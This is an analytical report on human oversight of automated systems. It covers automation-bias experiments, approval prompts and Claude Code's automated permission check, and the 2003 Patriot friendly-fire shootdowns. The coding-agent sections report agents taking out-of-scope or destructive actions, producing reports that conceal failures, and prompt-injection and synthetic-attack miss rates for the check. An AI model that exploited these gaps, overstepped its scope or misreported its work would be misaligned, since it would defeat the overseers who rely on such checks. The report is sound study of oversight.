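| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new AI product, not how they work with a real one. The table also has no column for radiologists working alone. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap between the columns may overstate the harm done by wrong ones.

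In a smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's markings and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14 with the AI, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. This suggests that extensive experience can protect people from being misled by an AI's false alarms, though 30 readings per group is too few to be confident of it.

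Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model. The group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

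All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion of AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, that the solution is better system design and not better education.

### When people reject good advice

A checker who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and is useless. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish detecting errors from the harder goal of intervening on bad outputs while relying on good ones. Researchers call the failure to rely on good outputs algorithm aversion. It can be just as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, an example given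 by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Physicians also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

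Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study who changes their mind after receiving advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, the kind of judgment that went wrong in the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. They then saw advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing.

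Participants switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge leads to the most reliance. But the differences are modest, and a switch is not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right.

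Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

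The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the paper seems to have included rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

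It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They receive training in AI and military decisions, but they were also more accurate in the practice rounds (77% against 52%) and took the survey three years later. The researchers still found a difference in automation bias after adjusting for practice scores, but say they cannot prove that training caused it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz cautions that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

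### Why people miss errors

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, which leads people to propose a single remedy, usually training. The experiments point to several causes.

People check less well when errors are rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Checking less carefully is partly a sensible use of time. Suppose the agent tidying the shared drive makes one bad deletion in every 1,000, and checking a deletion properly takes a minute. The approver then has to work for about 17 hours to find one mistake. She will probably start to skim, and will do so sooner as the agent improves.

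Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. A radiologist who sees a suggested rating first may look for features that fit it, even if she has plenty of time and is paying attention.

A heavier workload leaves less time for checking. Skitka found that participants with an aid rated the task just as difficult as those without one and were no better with the joystick, even though an aid is supposed to free up attention. Mitchell and colleagues point out that remembering an agent's goal, its plan and everything it has already done adds to the workload. People also defer to an AI's output more often when it is harder to corroborate independently, according to the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

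Sometimes people cannot check a machine because it is their only source of facts. Skitka's participants could consult accurate gauges, but in the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one identifying feature was completely hidden. Participants could not verify the advice in those rounds, and Kahn and colleagues excluded them from their count of errors. Users of agents are often in the same position because they read the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and note that agents can produce reports that conceal failures. The approver on the shared drive needs to see the file itself or a record kept by the server, not only the agent's reason for deleting the file.

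Loss of skill, the cause Bainbridge stressed, acts more slowly. Mitchell and colleagues gather recent evidence for it, including developers' feeling of distance from the code they have to review and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This evidence is indirect, because a change in a writer's brain activity doesn't show that an overseer catches fewer errors. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same overseers on planted errors before and after months of working with the machine.

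### Which remedies worked

In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested several remedies at once on 144 students. Some worked alone, and others worked with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
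| --- | --- |
| Participants may check the aid | 3.84 |
| Participants must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Participants must check it, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the two errors significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong instructions, and those who received it still followed more than two of the six. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the co-pilot had a significant effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

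The result for pairs is relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. Skitka's pairs shared one task, so each person could assume the other was watching. Separate confirmation should work better if the second person doesn't simply trust the first.

Two experiments found no clear benefit from telling people that they were accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-type "glass cockpit" pilots fly simulated flights, and telling some of them that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said that they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing indications that had never appeared, so an overseer's honest statement that she checked something is weak evidence that she did.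 In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that a machine's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation from the system that made the mistake may make the mistake more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), say the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Separate ratings may have helped because they gave people something to compare with the application.

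The most promising recent result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour was based on the average rating that three other language models gave the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

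The trial tested the two cues together, so its results don't show which one worked. If it was the traffic light, three other machines were doing some of the error detection in place of the physician. That may be a good arrangement, but it leaves the physician exposed to errors that all three machines miss, and a green light on a wrong answer could make those errors harder to catch.

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to make people decide before they see the advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all did this, and the cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered. Deciding first would also leave an agent's user with most of the job, because they would have to work out which files to delete before looking at the agent's list.

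Another option is to improve the machine where its errors mislead people. BrainFacts describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then adjusted the model to make it less likely to mislead the clinicians, which didn't require the clinicians to be more vigilant.

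### From single answers to streams of actions

In most of these experiments, people judge one recommendation at a time, and it stays pending until they respond. Even in the large experiment *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people accepted or flagged separate values that an AI had extracted from tables. But an agent's actions depend on each other. For example, an agent might ask to move a contract into the drafts folder and, an hour later, ask to empty that folder. Each request looks harmless, so an approver could reasonably allow both and still lose the contract. Single-answer experiments cannot measure this kind of error.

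The flight simulator comes closer to the conditions of watching a fast agent, because events kept arriving whether or not the participant was ready. But it presented only 100 events in about 67 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. In the shared drive example, the agent deleted 4,000 client records in that time. We can therefore infer little from the participants' error rates about how well a person would monitor an agent working at that speed, except that the person is unlikely to do better than the participants did.

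The planted errors were also unusually common. The aid failed in about 12% of the simulator events, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the physicians' cases. If people become less watchful as errors become rarer, their detection rate at work may be lower than in these experiments. Other differences could raise this rate. No patient was at risk in the experiments, the students took part for course credit, and professionals may notice things in their own files that a stranger would miss. The experiments support the general finding that people overlook many machine errors, but a safety case for an agent should not use percentages from them.

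Omission errors are the most worrying result for agents, because none of the remedies in Skitka's second experiment reduced them. If an agent asks for approval only when it classes an action as risky, its user is in the same position as the students whose aid gave no alert. The company can avoid some of this by setting a rule on the file server for which deletions need approval, independent of the agent's assessment. The approver would then see the request to delete the contract, but she would still have to recognise it as a mistake.

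## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on its user's computer. Before a risky step, it can show a permission prompt with the command it is about to run and wait for the user to approve or reject it. This prompt is an approval gate, the purest form of live control. Coverage and remediation are close to 100% for actions that trigger a prompt, so the gate's value depends almost entirely on the user's detection rate.

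### What a prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows the text of a command, which may not reveal what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for deleting old build files before recompiling a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it clears a folder of temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its whole history. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so the user would have to open the other file to know what will be deleted.

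The researchers' remedy is to run the command first in a sealed environment, list what it changed, and have an AI model judge those effects. If the model rejects them, the system restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks in which the researchers had hidden the harm inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with this method, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The method blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. It cannot undo anything that has left the sealed environment, such as an email, so the researchers cut off network access. A human approver could use the same list of effects, although the researchers did not test this.

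### Putting an automated check at the gate

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its user for approval by default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, an AI model makes most of the approval decisions that the user used to make.

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The model checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, tuned to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length about the actions it flagged.

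The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. The explanations therefore cannot lead the checking model to approve a bad action, but it also has less information to judge by. For example, if the agent proposes cancelling a job by its number, the checking model cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

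When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At Anthropic, an agent once tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

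Before launch, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real agent actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check let 17% of them through, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

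Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded against the company's latest models, so the result is mostly evidence about the models and provides little about the check. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, asked for more independent confirmation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, gave the check a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it against some of them.

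### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

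The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers blocked.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the decline may come from differences between people, because those who click through prompts without reading are more likely to reach the fiftieth than those who study each one. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

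The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that developers at work catch only one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when it runs longer without stopping. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong. However, the study used clearly dangerous commands, which an automated check should find easiest to recognise.

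The testers also worked in a controlled environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 31% of the survey respondents said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects, and three interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment. Developers protecting their own systems may therefore do better than 13.6%, though the study doesn't show by how much.

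The human rate was quite different in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

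Their job was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreach. Yan's measure also differs from Anthropic's, because an unrequested action is not always unwelcome. About 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as a miss. Each of the other six overreaching actions was approved only 21% to 35% of the time. This suggests that people can do much better than Anthropic's testers when prompts are few and readable, but those conditions are rare when a coding agent is in the middle of a long task.

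### What developers approve in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. As with the Durham police, the rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since most requests may be harmless. The planted commands in the August study are better evidence, because the correct response was always to reject them.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, since a plan arrives once and concerns what the user wants done. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people detect danger. The rejections do show real involvement, because people use their judgment at this stage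 and change what the agent does.

Users' settings are more revealing, because they show how many people have removed the approval step altogether. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing everything. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. For those sessions, an automated check should be compared with no check. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, so the commands they covered are checked again.

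In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful review defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found little evidence that those who are strict about code are also stricter about commands. Among users who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace reviewing commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password and leave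 no trace in the code.

Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the other respondents. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what the agent had changed, were however less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they are better evidence of which habits go together than of how common each habit is.

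### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at whether these approval habits lead to harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

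These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, about six manual sessions and about seven automatic ones would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate of harm despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Without knowing how many sessions each flagged group came from, nobody can calculate how often harm occurs in either mode.

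The users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them. The comparison is consistent with the August experiment but adds little independent support for its result.

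### When the user leaves the limits unsaid

The commands in the August study were dangerous no matter who asked for them. Agents also make mistakes by running an ordinary command on the wrong target. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 tasks where this could happen, such as cleaning up old files. The user's aim was clear in each task, but the researchers deliberately left its limits or risks vague.

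The system let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Some of these never reached the checking model, because the agent had edited a file inside the project instead of running a command. Of those the model did examine, it missed 70.3%. Ji and colleagues do not treat their results as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, since they built their tasks to be ambiguous and Anthropic drew its cases from real use. Judging the check requires both figures, because real users give vague instructions too.

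Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain most of the misses in a follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the check approved the deletion.

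The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. (The starting rates differ from those above because the checks' results vary between runs.) All three also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

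Those limits were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. A real user will forget some. Stating the limits also doesn't guarantee that a check will enforce them. Codex's check sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because it rated the risk as moderate.

The best argument for having a person approve each action is that a user who reads the request can apply a rule she never thought to state. She knows that the files belong to a colleague, but the automated check lacks that information unless she writes it down. Neither Ji nor Yang gave the ambiguous requests to people, though, so their results do not show how often she would notice the problem.

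| Test | Kind of action | Missed by people | Missed by the automated check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous planted command | 86% | 11% |
| Anthropic, before launch | Real action beyond what the user wanted | Not tested | 17% |
| Yan | Unrequested everyday action, described in plain language | 40% | None; it referred all seven to the user |
| Ji and colleagues | Action beyond limits that the request left vague | Not tested | 81% |
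| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code only | The same tasks on a newer version | Not tested | 54% to 67%, or 8% with the limits stated |

Only two of these tests measured human behavior. In Yan's, the automated check referred overreaching actions to participants for a decision, and they approved 46% of them. A check that refers every doubtful case to a person therefore depends on that person's judgment.

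Yan also tried letting people set rules beforehand. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than the people who were asked about every action. The "never" rules stopped everything they covered, but participants set only 16 of them.

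### Changes to live systems

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). People in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the recommendation makes sense if someone reviewing a few important commands is much more careful than a tester clicking through dozens.

Some developers review an agent's actions more carefully when the stakes are high, but high stakes alone do not seem to make people careful. About 77% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. But in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types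 of action without close review more often than other developers did.

A team can require a person's approval for these changes and still use the automated check for other actions. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that Vorwerck also describes, the platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and the check judges the rest. When people no longer have to review routine requests, they are more likely to read the few that remain properly.

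### From gate to veto

Experienced users had begun to stop approving actions one by one before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

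Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they have replaced an approval gate with a veto. The company acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the product's default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The figures are also averages across many people, so they don't show that individual users start watching more closely when they stop approving each action.

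People mostly interrupt agents to steer them, and less often to prevent damage. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic's own model classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some users already had what they needed. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, about 65% of respondents said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

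A user who stops approving each command and follows the agent's overall direction instead loses little ability to steer it, and may gain some. An agent that has chosen the wrong approach usually needs many steps to do much harm with it, and a user who follows the overall direction may notice the problem sooner than one who judges each command separately. If she had been approving commands by reflex, she gives up a control that was barely working.

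A veto offers less protection against a single irreversible command. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion within it can finish in less than one. With only a veto, the user has to recognise the danger before the agent acts, without a prompt to warn her. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will take about eight that nobody can undo. For those eight, moving from a gate to a veto reduces human control unless an automated check or a limit set in advance takes the gate's place.

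The veto also works only if someone is watching the screen. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. An engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to review. He could set the task beforehand and review the results afterward, but he couldn't veto anything while he slept. Any control overnight came from the automated check and the engineers' ban on certain commands.

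Agents can make up for part of this by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions involve the person when her knowledge is useful, for instance to say whose files the agent may delete. This works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

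Anthropic argues from these data that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The August study supports the case against requiring approval, because its testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands and would still have complied with such a law. There is not yet comparable evidence that monitoring and intervention work better. The February data show how often users interrupt, but not how many harmful actions they stop in time. To measure that, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in work that users can interrupt, and count how often users stop the agent before those actions take effect.

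## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have worked for decades with machines that propose or start an action within seconds, which a trained operator must stop if it is wrong. Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, works this way in one of its modes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and stopped at least eight. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. British and American investigators later examined what the crews could see, how long they had, and which earlier decisions had limited their choices.

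### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with two operators. Their screens show a map of the sky with icons that mark each object as friend, foe or unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The software classifies each object the radar follows, called a track, by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A missile cannot reply, and neither can an aircraft whose equipment has failed.

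John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, which makes the operator an approval gate. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the operator has only a veto. In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

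The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not work through the steps of a ballistic missile engagement fast enough. The Army left the war confident in the mode and kept using it. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has begun.

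Iraq in 2003 was a poor setting for such a system because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

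### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, and at 2:48 a.m. local time the pilot had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF challenge. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings.

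The summary doesn't specify the firing mode, but it describes a crew that decided to launch, so this was probably a bad approval rather than a late veto. According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

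A minute was long enough for the crew to think, but they had almost no information to use. The software had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track as hostile, so a crew that took the silence as independent confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without it.

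The board listed eight contributory factors, all of which existed before the symbol appeared on the screen. Several of them directly narrowed what the crew could know or do:

| Earlier choice | Effect on the crew's decision |
| --- | --- |
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | A Tornado in a normal descent met the criteria |
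| The rules of engagement let crews fire in self-defence at a track classified this way | The crew needed no further evidence |
| The battery was operating while its communications equipment was still in transit from the US | The crew reached headquarters only by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture |
| The battery had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used | Only the encrypted Mode 4 could identify a friendly aircraft |
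| Training concentrated on generic threats, not false alarms | The crew had little practice in doubting the symbol |

The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than their place on the list suggests, because if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either. The communications gap probably mattered more, since the board thought a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as friendly.

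Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons, which would make every such alarm in the war false. The crew couldn't have known that on the third day of the air campaign, but whoever set the criteria could at least have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to use.

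US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, put more weight on the aircraft's faulty equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The software could still pick a target, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This improvised approval step failed within ten days.

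On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

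The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so readying a launcher was enough to fire it. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two missiles launched and killed White.

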